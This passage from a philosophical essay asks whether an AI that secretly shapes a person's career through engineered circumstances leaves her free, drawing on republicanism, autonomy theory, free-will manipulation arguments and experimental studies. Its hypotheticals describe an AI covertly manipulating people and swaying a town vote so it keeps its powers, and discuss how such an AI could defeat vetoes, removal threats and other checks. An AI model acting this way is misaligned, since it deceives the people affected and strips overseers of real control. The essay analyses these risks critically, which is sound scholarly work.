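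Gädeke (2019) argues that domination has a structural dimension, which distinguishes it from opportunistic power such as a mugger's. Much of A's power might be structural in this sense. It could depend on the contracts that let A run the buses, the laws that protect its owners, and people's habit of looking for work only on its website. People could change all of these without making A any less intelligent.

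### Vetoes, removal, contestation and divided power

B can control what A does without supervising all of it. Schmidt borrows Pettit's comparison with riding a horse. A rider is in control when she pulls on the reins, but also when the horse is already going her way or she lets it wander, provided she could pull it back. Similarly, B could leave A alone most of the time and still be in control, provided B could step in.

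The simplest check on A's power is to give B a veto. If A had to tell B what it planned and stop when she objected, it could hardly have broken her pipe. But A would still decide what to propose and when. A veto also wouldn't protect B if A withheld information, since she couldn't object to A not mentioning an apprenticeship she had never heard of.

People can also remove A for failing to help, so the threat of removal covers failures to act. It works as a check only if they could manage without A. If A runs the buses, the hospital and the payroll, they have a strong reason never to switch it off, so their threat to do so is not very credible. They would fail the eyeball test much as workers do in a town with only one employer. To keep the threat credible, they would have to pay to keep some human bus drivers in practice.

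One person usually can't remove A by herself, though. Pettit says B has enough control over the state if she has an equal share of influence over it, since a larger share would let her dominate everyone else. Kolodny and Simpson doubt that a tiny share gives her any control of her own. A could ruin B's career and still win every vote about its future by keeping ten million other people happy.

B therefore needs a way to appeal particular decisions to someone other than A. Sparrow quotes Pettit's suggestion that power stops being arbitrary when people can more or less effectively challenge decisions that don't answer to their interests or ideas. B can only challenge a decision if she knows it was made. Schmidt's standard is that a watchful person should be able to detect each nudge and understand its purpose without unreasonable effort. He also distinguishes control from consent, since someone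 who agrees to a power and then loses all say over it no longer controls it.

Schmidt argues that governments can meet this standard. The European Union's farm subsidies affect the price of B's vegetables in ways that few shoppers could explain, but she could find out how if she made the effort. A default is easier to understand. In February 2018, the upper house of the Dutch parliament voted by 38 to 36 to register citizens as organ donors unless they opt out, as Schmidt recounts in LSE's *The power to nudge* (2018). Politicians debated this nudge in public, anyone can opt out, and a later parliament can reverse it.

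A probably couldn't meet the same standard. Critics of the Dutch law could understand it about as well as its supporters did, but an investigator looking into B's career might have to pick out one moved advert and one late bus from thousands of innocent changes and work out what they were for.

Schmidt also cites some early evidence that nudges still work when people know about them. In one experiment, telling people about a default for instructions on their future medical care didn't make the default less effective. This is good news for governments that want to nudge openly, but it suggests that disclosure alone may give B little control over what A does to her, so she also needs someone with the power to stop A.

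The remaining possibility is to divide the power. Lovett and Pettit, following James Madison, recommend putting the powers of government in many hands, and people could require several AIs to agree before any acted. B would then depend on at least one AI refusing to join the others, like the slave with three masters. If the AIs were copies of one system, they might become a capable team almost at once, since each could work out what the others wanted and which plan they would choose. Dividing the power between different kinds of institution would be safer. For instance, A could recommend changes to the bus timetable, while a council ran the buses and a court heard complaints.

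Schmidt's argument for more public nudging also relies on balancing one power against another. Companies already nudge people secretly and without democratic control, so he thinks a government that nudges openly can reduce the uncontrolled influence in people's lives. By the same reasoning, a publicly controlled A might protect B from a private one. The public one would probably have to be at least as capable as the private one, and the public would then have to control it.

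### When A influences the people who control it

All these checks have the same problem. People have to decide how to use them, and A, unlike a horse with its rider, may be able to persuade those people that they wanted what A wants.

Suppose A does whatever B tells it. If she asks for help with plumbing, it helps her become a plumber, and if she asks for help with blogging, it helps her blog. A can determine which she asks for if it also arranges what she reads and whom she meets. It then gets the result it wanted by obeying her, even though she seems to have complete control. Sen's decisiveness condition also fails to rule this out.

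The same thing can happen with a public vote. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to keep A, and without any influence from A, 400 would vote to keep it and 600 to remove it. A manages to change the mind of each opponent with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. On average it wins over

600 × 0.2 = 120

of them, so it gets about 520 votes. It needs only 101 converts for a majority, and it would get at least that many about 98% of the time. A then respects the result. The vote was binding and nobody interfered with the count, but A largely decided the outcome.

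Human governments also influence the voters who are supposed to control them. Democracies cope with this through opposition parties and newspapers that don't depend on the government. These checks weaken if the opposition drafts its speeches with A's help and the newspapers use A to check their facts.

Pettit's account at least lets us describe what has gone wrong. He wants B's protection to hold even if A's wishes change, and we can apply the same requirement to her instructions to A. If B would have asked for help with blogging had A needed a blogger, she isn't really controlling A. Her control is genuine if her orders would have been the same whatever A wanted, even though A's honest answers may have affected them.

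If A passes this test only because it happens not to care what B does, B's freedom again depends on A's attitude. Other people therefore have to make sure that A keeps passing it, but A may influence them too, as well as anyone appointed to watch over them.

People can make this harder for A, without eliminating the problem, by having its powers lapse unless two-thirds of the voters renew them. In the town of 1,000, A would then need 667 votes, so it would have to convert 267 of the 600 opponents (about 45%) instead of 101. But the town might then lose an A that 60% of its people wanted to keep for good reasons.

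They could also ask some people to live without A for a year and compare their opinions with everyone else's. If 40% of this group wanted to keep A and 52% of the rest did, the difference would be a warning sign of manipulation but not proof, because people who use A may simply have learned how useful it is.

Forbidding A to discuss its own powers wouldn't make it neutral. If A knows that it has caused forty bus accidents, its silence will help it win the vote. A second AI could argue for removing A, but voters would then depend on the second AI's honesty, and both might prefer a town that relies on AIs.

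The most reliable protection is to limit what A can do, so that B's safety doesn't depend on what anyone later decides. If A has no access to the buses, it can't delay them, whatever B has come to want. People should probably set such limits early, before A has much influence on their opinions, and make the limits slow to repeal. That would give B's neighbours time to hear from people who don't rely on A before they vote to put it in charge of the buses.

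## Freedom as authorship of one's own choices

If B asks A for help with plumbing, or votes to keep A in charge of the buses, she controls A only if the request or the vote is really hers. Some philosophers think that whether a person's choices are really hers is what matters most about freedom. On their view, A can influence B a great deal and still leave her free, as long as the choice she makes is her own.

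Part of the view's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to invent her values from nothing. The philosopher John Christman begins *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) by accepting that no person is self-made. B got her values from her parents, her friends and the books she happened to read, and they are still hers. The view also handles the two-box case easily, because B wanted money before A offered her any, but the career case depends on what makes a desire B's own.

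### Wanting to want

The best-known answer comes from Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want one is a second-order desire. He was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

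Frankfurt compared three addicts, all of whom will take the drug whatever happens. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stop, but he always acts on the craving. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. But his will isn't free, since he would have acted on the craving even if he hadn't wanted to.

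Suppose B now wants to be a plumber and is glad she acted on that desire rather than her desire to blog. By Frankfurt's standard, she took up plumbing freely, even though A moved the advert and broke the pipe. If she wishes she had acted on her desire to blog, she is more like the unwilling addict. But suppose that if B had wanted to stay a blogger, A would have kept rearranging her surroundings until she gave in. Then B is like the willing addict, who acts freely without having a free will.

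Frankfurt recognized that someone might have deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. He held that both people could then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light can each be fully responsible for turning it on. That may be the right way to assign blame, but B could be fully responsible for becoming a plumber and still have a complaint about A.

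Watson objected that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to be content with their lives, might well have the desires they want to have. Frankfurt's distinctions explain what is wrong with a compulsion, but they don't explain the problem with indoctrination, which is how someone came to approve of her desires.

### Approving without interference

Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy has two requirements, which Vice (1999) quotes in *Personal Autonomy*. A person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced her in a way that makes this identification "in some way alien" to her. The second requirement, which Dworkin called procedural independence, deals with influence by restricting how she arrives at her values, but not what they are. She can therefore autonomously become a nun or a soldier if nobody manipulated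 the reflection that led to her choice.

In the career case, we have to separate A's influence on what B wants from its influence on whether she approves of wanting it. Suppose the advert and the leaking pipe made her keen on plumbing, and she then spent a fortnight discussing it with her sister and a retired plumber, neither of whom A had influenced. She would meet Dworkin's conditions, but not if she approved of the change only because A had picked a wet Monday, when she would have approved of any job except blogging.

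It is hard to say which influences spoil reflection. The list in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* includes psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning, but anyone who uses it has to decide what counts as each. Some definitions of manipulation include the leaking pipe and others don't, so people who apply Dworkin's test will disagree about that case.

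Dworkin later stopped requiring identification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Instead, he made the ability to ask whether one identifies with a desire part of autonomy. This change does little to help B, because she could have asked herself at any time whether she really wanted to be a plumber, and A knew that she wouldn't.

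### Looking back at how a desire arose

Christman's answer was to examine the history of the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman set out in 1991. B is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
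- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman's version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, requires that B would not feel deeply alienated from the desire if she now reflected on it in light of how it arose. Alienation is stronger than doubt. An alienated B would feel the desire as something like an outside force and would want to get rid of it. Wry acceptance, without enthusiasm, is enough to meet the requirement. In Christman's example, a revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would disown the cause on finding out, her autonomy is in question. Someone who thinks her upbringing was too strict, on the other hand, may still accept the character it gave her.

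The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the career case. If someone had told B at the bus stop that A had delayed the bus to make her read the advert, she would probably have resisted by refusing to read further, so the desire isn't autonomous under the 1991 conditions. Ten years later, she may be furious about the pipe and still have no wish to give up plumbing, so the desire is autonomous under the later version.

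The earlier version relies on B's views from before A has had much time to influence her, but it rules out too much. A child who fought every piano lesson may grow into an adult who loves playing, and it would be odd to say that the love isn't hers. The later version handles the pianist better but gives A more room to steer B. A can predict how B would feel if she learned everything, and only has to choose a career she wouldn't then disown. Since she was torn between two careers, she probably wouldn't disown either.

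The table applies the three tests, with Christman's in its later version, to four ways in which the career case might turn out.

| How B feels about wanting to be a plumber | Frankfurt | Dworkin | Christman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad, and would still be glad if she knew what A did | Hers | Hers, if nothing distorted her reflection | Hers |
| Glad, but would disown the desire if she knew | Hers | Hers, if A influenced only the desire | Not hers |
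| Wishes that her desire to blog had won | Not hers | Not hers | Not hers, if the desire feels alien |
| Glad only because A trained her to approve of whatever it arranges | Hers | Not hers | Not hers, if the training distorts her reflection |

### When A shapes the approval too

All three tests rely on B's judgement of her own desires, and A can shape that judgement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general worry that if manipulation can taint a desire, it can also taint B's approval of that desire. The approval then needs a further approval, and so on without end.

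This problem is mostly theoretical with human manipulators, because few of them plan more than a level or two ahead, but it is practical with A. If A has a 0.99 probability of getting the answer it wants at each level, independently of the others, then requiring ten levels of approval still leaves it about a 90% chance of success (0.99¹⁰).

Frankfurt replied that B can stop the series of higher-order desires without being arbitrary. If she commits decisively to wanting plumbing, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and no further question arises. This describes quite well how people stop deliberating. But A can make B decisive, and thoroughly indoctrinated people are often decisive.

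Other philosophers treat no level as decisive, and hold that B's desires are hers when her motives, standards and principles fit together. Christman rejected this in *Autonomy and Personal History* because someone could manipulate an entire life "coherently". For example, A could manipulate B for thirty years and leave her with a consistent set of values.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's structural response to the regress with procedural ones such as Christman's. Christman restricts what may influence the reflection. It can't be the product of drugs, torture, intimidation, an education that left B hardly able to raise questions, or anything else that guarantees a particular result. This is an obstacle for A, because B's approval wouldn't count if A had trained her to give it. But A can leave B's judgement intact and, out of all the careers A could lead her into, pick one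 it already knows she will approve of.

We could also treat people's motives as their own, as *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) suggests, and look into their history only when someone has a specific reason for doubt. That is sensible between human beings, but once people know that A can steer them, they have a reason to doubt nearly everything they want.

A better reply is that B's judgement never had to be free of influence. Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn from others how to reflect, argue and trust themselves, and continue to need others to do so. Paul Benson argues that autonomy requires some self-worth, because a person has to trust her own capacity to decide. Christman (2025) mentions Anderson's idea that autonomy needs social "scaffolding", which includes technology and the built environment as well as relationships. If B's teachers and friends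 gave her these abilities, their influence helps explain why her choices are her own.

On this view the regress doesn't arise, because B never had a part of herself free of others' influence for A to spoil. Her freedom depends on whether A's influence strengthens or weakens her ability to judge. A strengthens it by showing her how to compare two job offers, and weakens it by making her feel that she always gets such decisions wrong. The leaking pipe gave B some confidence in her practical skills, but no chance to question A as she could have questioned a teacher.

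A could build up B's abilities and steer her at the same time. B's parents, teachers and friends disagreed with one another, so she had to work some things out for herself. If A gave B all her help in learning to reason, she might become an excellent reasoner without ever hearing the best arguments for blogging.

### B's decisions across many possible lives

All these replies depend on B's judgement, but A has already influenced B. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a forum post, proposes a definition of B's decisions under which A would be unable to influence them.

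An earlier forum post, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, argued that foreknowledge alone doesn't take away anyone's agency. Everything B does already obeys the laws of physics, and she still decides what to do. If A showed her a proof that she would become a plumber, she could ignore it and blog instead, which would make the proof wrong.

Several commenters were unconvinced. One argued that anyone who can choose the inputs and predict how they affect an outcome can determine that outcome. Someone who lights a stove under a kettle boils the water, even without controlling every process inside the kettle. Another commenter agreed that B would still be the one deciding, but saw little use in this if A could arrange for her always to decide what A wanted. The author answered that when manipulation is that strong, the person is no longer present to decide.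 That answer works only if the definition of B stays the same whatever A does to her.

The later post's definition comes from an analogy with computer programs. A program's code settles what it will do for every possible input, and a machine that does something else isn't running that program. People are less tidy, since B might turn out very differently depending on whom she meets. So the definition uses all the lives she could lead:

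1. Take every hypothetical history of B, each one a life story in as much detail as we like, so that together they cover all possible influences on her.
2. Discard the histories in which something overpowers her, for example by rewriting her brain. Some of those that remain contain no superintelligent AI and no supremely skilled swindlers. In others, B's ability to think improves in mild and benign ways.
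3. Combine what B decides in the remaining histories. The result is what she would legitimately decide.

One simple way to combine them is a weighted average,

R = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is the probability that B chooses plumbing in one kind of legitimate history, and each *w* is the weight we give to that kind. The weights add up to 1.

This sum has no term for what A actually does. B's decision in any one history depends on her circumstances, but the collection of histories covers all circumstances, so as a whole it depends only on her. In the career case, A raises the actual chance that B will become a plumber to 0.99 without changing R. However, we must define B as she is before A influences her, because otherwise A could change her first and collect her histories afterwards.

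### Choosing and weighing the histories

Somebody has to decide which histories to discard. The later post proposes leaving this mostly to B herself, as she is within the histories, so that the process settles on a set of histories whose Bs approve of that set. But there may be more than one such set. Suppose the Bs who grow up without AI think that only AI-free histories are legitimate, while the Bs who grow up with a gentle AI tutor think that only theirs are, because without the tutor B knows too little to judge. The Bs in each set approve of their own set, so we can't use their approval to choose between the sets. If A chooses, it may be choosing B's career.

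A commenter on the earlier post asked about someone who mindlessly repeats whatever a cult leader tells her. The commenter thought obeying was still her choice, and she could reappear by changing it. Whether we should keep or discard her history depends on which influences we count as overpowering, so the proposal can't replace an account of manipulation.

The legitimate histories will also give different probabilities. B might hear about the apprenticeship now, in a month or never, and all of these seem legitimate. Her chances of becoming a plumber are then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. With equal weights, R is about 0.53, which slightly favours plumbing. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, R is 0.46, which favours blogging. The choice of weights, which is no more neutral than A's dice were, can therefore change which career R favours.

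The earlier post's author hoped that a person's different paths of reflection might lead to coherent values, even if only within smaller clusters of paths. On some matters they probably would. If B accepts a life of addiction in almost none of her histories, that is good evidence that she doesn't want one, whatever A has persuaded her to say today. A could therefore use the collection of histories to rule out terrible outcomes. It will help least where B is torn, as she is between her two careers.

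B can't inspect the collection either. A has no power over what B would have decided, but if only A can work that out, B has to take A's word for it.

### Choices that B makes only in hypotheticals

Suppose we solved these problems and found that B chooses plumbing in nearly all of her legitimate histories. A then secretly arranges for her to become a plumber. According to the proposal, A has carried out B's decision, even though nobody asked the actual B.

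The later post's author accepts a stranger future in which people might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination and still influence the world through their decisions there. The author adds that they might decide to keep a more concrete form.

An executor who follows a dead woman's will respects her wishes but doesn't make her free. Similarly, a perfect opinion poll wouldn't entitle a government to cancel an election. B needs freedom in the life she is living, where she may want to do something that most of the imagined versions of her wouldn't. If those versions are detailed enough to be people, they may be making real choices, but A is then managing B's life based on what other people chose.

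### Deciding for B

In the career case, A shapes B's decision, but B still makes it. She reads the advert, mends the pipe, thinks it over and applies. One participant in *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* thought that if an AI arranged every input to people's choices, they would lose all control but "not necessarily" their agency, which seems true of B. A would be making the decision for her if its judgement replaced hers. That would happen if A applied for the apprenticeship in her name, or if she asked it which career to take up and did whatever it answered.

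A can influence B's decision without making it for her. A commenter on the earlier post imagined a superintelligence helping a woman find a spouse by making a stranger's self-driving car bump into hers when both people were in the right frame of mind. The commenter compared this to a friend seating two people together at a dinner party. The superintelligence has arranged much of their meeting, but the two still have to decide whether they like each other. If B instead asks A whom to marry and obeys, A has made the decision, though its answer may have been its only influence on her.

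Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe two risks of chatbots that behave like caring companions. Users' decisions can "migrate to the system", or the system can shape them without the user noticing. The paper lists handing over important choices as one warning sign.

The tests of authorship detect hidden shaping better than they detect this kind of substitution. Suppose B asks A every morning what to wear, whether to ring her mother and which jobs to accept, and does as it suggests. She passes all three tests, because she likes being someone who takes good advice, came to that view by herself, and doesn't object to how she came to it.

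Some philosophers would deny that B is autonomous. They require what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls substantive independence, meaning that other people must not constrain how B forms her desires and plans, even if she accepted the constraint voluntarily. By this standard, the B who obeys A is not autonomous, but the nun and the soldier probably are not either. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that procedural conditions work if they take account of the past, present and future in which a choice emerges. One way to include the future would be to require that B can go back to making her own decisions. She could then let A manage her career this year, provided that she could manage it herself next year.

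Even when A correctly judges what someone feels, the judgement is still A's. Christman discusses Jude, the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is plainly in love with his cousin Sue but persuades himself, on reflection, that he feels only a friend's concern. A would know the truth before Jude did. It could help him find out for himself by asking why he breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of her leaving. If it moved him in with her instead, it would be right about his feelings but would have made the decision for him.

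### Losing the skill of deciding

B can go back to making her own decisions only if she keeps in practice. A reader of *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* suggested that a superintelligence would probably undermine free will simply because people would defer to it instead of developing and keeping skills, which might include controlling their short-term urges. The author replied that human decisions would remain necessary. Even if so, decisions made in hypothetical histories give the actual B no practice.

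*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) develops a similar worry, using the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting". A person opts when she makes a choice that transforms her, that she can't undo, and that leaves her still thinking about the alternatives she gave up. Choosing a career can be an example. In the illusion of opting, people seem to face meaningful choices of this kind while their ability to make them weakens.

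Suppose that after ten years of following A's advice, B can no longer compare two job offers by herself. Christman requires competence, including rationality and self-control, as well as authenticity, so on his account the loss would eventually count against B's autonomy. But basic autonomy is supposed to be a status that most adults have, so the standard is low, and B could lose a lot of skill before she fell below it.

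Her loss of skill may even make the test of alienation easier to pass. That test depends on how B would react if she thought about where her desires came from, and she will find less to object to if she is worse at thinking this through. The loss doesn't change the hypothetical histories, since they don't depend on what happens to the actual B.

Losing a skill doesn't always make someone less free. Few people can shoe a horse, and B is no less free if A does her long division. But she needs the skills that would let her question A, such as noticing that she has a decision to make, thinking of alternatives and asking for reasons. Relational accounts explain this best, because they treat these skills as something other people and technology can support or fail to support. How much people already rely on AI systems is an empirical question, but B could test her own reliance by spending a month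 each year making her own decisions. She would probably make some mistakes, and A would know in advance what they were and would have to let her make them.

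## Whether being shaped by an agent differs from being shaped by circumstance

Suppose a burst water main delays B's bus and damages a pipe in her kitchen. While she waits for the bus, she reads an advert for a plumbing course. When she mends the pipe, she discovers that she is good at it, and a year later she is a plumber. Most people would call this luck, and nobody would call her unfree. In a second case, the same things happen, but A has arranged the delay, the advert and the damaged pipe. If every step affects B in the same way in both cases, it isn't obvious why A's planning should make her any less free.

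Accounts of liberty disagree about this. If freedom means having open options, B is about equally free in both stories, and by Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires her wish to be a plumber is equally her own. If steering or domination is what makes people unfree, a burst main can't make her unfree, because it has no aims. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* treats behaviour as manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, so a technology can leave people manipulated even if it has no intentions. On that view, B might count as manipulated by the burst main if the water company had unjustly neglected her part of town. But people would have to agree on what is unjust before they could agree on who had been manipulated.

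### Plum and Ernie

Philosophers have mostly argued about this question as part of the debate over free will. Compatibilists think people can be free and responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. Derk Pereboom attacked that view with his four-case argument, which he set out at length in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In every case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and what varies is how he came to reason selfishly:

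1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning directly, from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where prior causes determine everything.

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, quotes Pereboom's description of Plum's state of mind, which was written to satisfy compatibilists. Plum has no irresistible urge to kill. He wants to act on the desire he acts on, and he would have decided differently in some situations if his reasons had been different. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible when neuroscientists control his reasoning, and that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. He concludes Plum isn't responsible even when he grew up normally,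 and neither is anyone else in such a world.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and exact state of a deterministic universe, so she can work out that a particular zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring the event about. She assembles the zygote and implants it in a woman. Ernie grows up with excellent self-control, thinks rationally about what to do, and does what Diana predicted. The argument's premises are that Ernie doesn't act freely and that his zygote doesn't differ in any way that matters from other zygotes in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, nobody in that universe acts freely.

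Diana resembles A more closely than Pereboom's neuroscientists do, because she never touches Ernie's reasoning. She only chooses where it starts.

### The hard line and the soft line

In *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), Michael McKenna gives the hard-line reply to Pereboom, resisting the attractive judgement that a radically manipulated person isn't free or responsible. He runs Pereboom's argument backwards, starting from the claim that it isn't clear that an ordinary person in a deterministic world lacks responsibility. If nothing relevant changes between that person and Plum, whom neuroscientists control in one of Pereboom's cases, it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility either. *In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* (2011) describes McKenna's version as a six-case argument that aims at a stalemate. It seems to achieve one, because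 showing only that two cases are alike doesn't show which verdict applies to both.

The hard line is easier to believe about Ernie than about Plum. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer imagines that a couple conceive Ernie in the usual way. Fischer thinks that even if they had very specific intentions about what Ernie would do thirty years later, those intentions would be irrelevant to whether he is responsible for doing it. Huoranszki similarly argues, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, that people's lack of control over the formation of their own zygotes can undermine responsibility only in exceptional conditions.

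Compatibilists who take the soft line agree that manipulated people aren't free, but say manipulation differs from ordinary causes. Frankfurt took this line in only one of two cases. He imagined a "Devil/neurologist" who might either keep intruding on someone's mind or give them a stable character and leave them to respond to the world with it. He thought constant intrusion would make the person unfree, but being given a stable character need not. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further, arguing that a person under direct manipulation isn't exercising intentional agency at all, because the manipulator's activity has become part of the causal process that produces the behaviour.

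Demetriou also took this approach in *The Soft-line Solution*. Matheson reports in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015) that Pereboom weakened his argument because of her reply, and argues that Pereboom didn't need to. In Pereboom's newer version, a neuroscientist presses a button just before Plum deliberates, which strengthens Plum's selfish reasoning instead of taking over his mind.

The soft line is most convincing when the manipulator works inside someone's head. A never does that in the career case, so soft-line replies would probably imply that B acts freely. A soft-liner could add that the planner's intention is itself a relevant difference, as some have said about Diana. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why a plan should matter when its effects on B are the same as those of a burst water main.

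### Responsible but not free

A person can have social liberty without being responsible for what they do, or the reverse. A prisoner who hits his cellmate is responsible for the blow, though he isn't free to leave the cell. Someone whose brain tumour makes her violent may not be responsible for what she does, even though nobody has restricted her liberty.

None of these positions settles whether A made B unfree. If Pereboom is right and determinism is true, B deserves no credit for becoming a plumber in either story, but we can still ask whether someone else was running her life. If McKenna is right, she may deserve full credit and still be less free because of A. If the soft line is right, she remains responsible as long as A doesn't interfere with her reasoning, but a republican would still say A dominates her.

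Pereboom's step-by-step method doesn't work for social liberty. Suppose A controls B through an implant, then suppose A merely trained her as a child, then that A arranged her surroundings, and finally that a burst water main changed them instead. Even if the implant makes her unfree, we can't conclude that the burst main does too, because social liberty is a relation between agents, and the last step removes the other agent. The presence of another agent is therefore a relevant difference by definition. But this means only that it takes an agent to remove B's social liberty, not that every agent who shapes her does so.

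### Divine providence

The oldest detailed discussion of an agent in A's position is theological. In 1588 Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, tried to explain how God could plan the whole of history while people made free choices that no prior cause determined. He divided God's knowledge into three parts:

- *Natural knowledge* covers what is necessary and what is possible.
- *Middle knowledge* covers what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation.
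- *Free knowledge* covers what will actually happen, given what God decides to create.

Middle knowledge might include the fact that if B were at that bus stop on a wet Monday, she would freely decide to take up plumbing. According to Molina, God doesn't make this true, but if he wants her to be a plumber, he can put her at the bus stop. He can't avoid influencing her choice either, because whichever world he creates, he knows what she will choose in it.

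In *The Nature of Necessity* (1974), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga distinguished two ways God can bring something about. God *strongly* actualises whatever he causes directly, such as the rain and the late bus. He *weakly* actualises B's decision if he strongly actualises a situation in which he knows she will freely make it. If B wouldn't freely choose plumbing in any situation, God can't bring it about that she freely chooses it, even though it's possible for her to do so. Plantinga used this limit to argue that even an omnipotent God might have been unable to create a world with moral good and no moral evil.

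The distinction separates an implant from the career case, because A would directly cause, or "strongly actualise", the desire it implanted. It doesn't separate the career case from the two-box case, because in both A directly causes only some facts about B's surroundings and relies on her to make the expected choice.

Critics object that the God of Molinism is a manipulator. William Hasker complained that such a God would know exactly how to get what he wanted from people. Defenders such as Thomas Flint, in *Divine Providence* (1998), stress that God doesn't cause people's free choices, and that what B would do at the bus stop is up to her. That is correct, but a con man doesn't cause his victim's choice in this sense either. Even if B's responses are all up to her, God decides which of them she gets to make.

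Molinists can also say that God loves people and, having created them, has an authority over them that no human manipulator has. This could justify what he does, much as Luck thought a good superintelligence might justifiably dominate people. But a justification for arranging B's life doesn't show that she is free while God arranges it. A also can't claim the same authority, because A didn't create her.

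Another objection is that middle knowledge may be impossible. If nothing determines B's free choices, and she never stands at that bus stop, it's hard to see what could make it true that she would have chosen plumbing there. A doesn't need such a truth, because it can work with probabilities. It might know only that B has a 0.8 chance of becoming a plumber if it speaks and a 0.3 chance if it stays silent. A would then be less sure than God of what B will do, but nearly as sure of how many people in a large group will become plumbers. If A speaks to 1,000 people like B, it can expect about 800 plumbers, give or take 25, compared with about 300 if it says nothing.

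### Experiments on manipulation

Researchers have tested when people regard a manipulated person as free or responsible. Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who calmly decides to kill a woman he hates. In one version, Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, took Bill from an orphanage as a baby and scripted his upbringing to produce that hatred. In the other, Dr Z was about to do this, but another family adopted Bill and he came to hate the woman by chance. Of those who read the second version, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read the first.

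Sripada had also asked participants whether Bill lacked true information and whether the killing failed to reflect who he was deep down. Their answers statistically accounted for 82% of the gap, and the remainder wasn't significant. Another 120 people read the Dr Z version with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong and knew the truth about his victim. This time 66% agreed that he acted of his own free will.

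This suggests that people object less to the plan than to the damage they assume it did. The statistics don't prove that, however, because deciding that Bill is a puppet may itself lead someone to say that the killing doesn't reflect his true self.

*Manipulating morality*, by Phillips and Shaw, describes a closer match for the two stories about B. Participants read about a government that destroyed farm machinery and food stores, after which hungry workers raided a village and killed people. Some were told that the government did this by mistake, and others that it did so to provoke the raid, without the workers knowing. Among 78 people, average agreement that the workers deserved blame was 5.32 when the government had made a mistake and 4.35 when it had planned the raid.

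In both versions of a further study with 334 people, the workers were in the same situation and the government wanted them to attack one particular village. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking that village (3.89) than for attacking a different one (4.27).

Phillips and Shaw used four different stories with 300 people to check whether readers had imagined greater hunger when the government planned it. People agreed much more that the planner "made" the others act when it had intended them to (5.27 against 3.51), but they didn't think the situation itself had pushed the others any harder. So people treat a plan as different from an accident, even when they think the pressure was equal. Phillips and Shaw suggest that jurors may do the same in entrapment cases, and blame a defendant less if the police created the temptation on purpose.

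Those studies don't separate the planner's intention from the planner's methods. Murray and Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017) separates the two in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of its six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee far below. A businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man called Cedric. Murray and Lombrozo added the features of manipulation one at a time and asked people to rate the businessman's responsibility from 1 to 7. The results table gives average ratings across all six stories.

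| What the tourist's role now includes | Businessman's responsibility without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing that the businessman will jump up | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Intending him to jump up | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending him to cause the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Using a drug or similar means to bypass his reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

(The ratings for foresight are lower because the businessman there only foresaw the death, while in the other rows he intended it.)

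Foresight made no significant difference, intention made a small one, and bypassing made a large one. When the tourist planned the killing but only changed the businessman's surroundings, people still held the businessman responsible. If they judged B the same way, they would think her largely responsible for becoming a plumber, since A changed only her surroundings.

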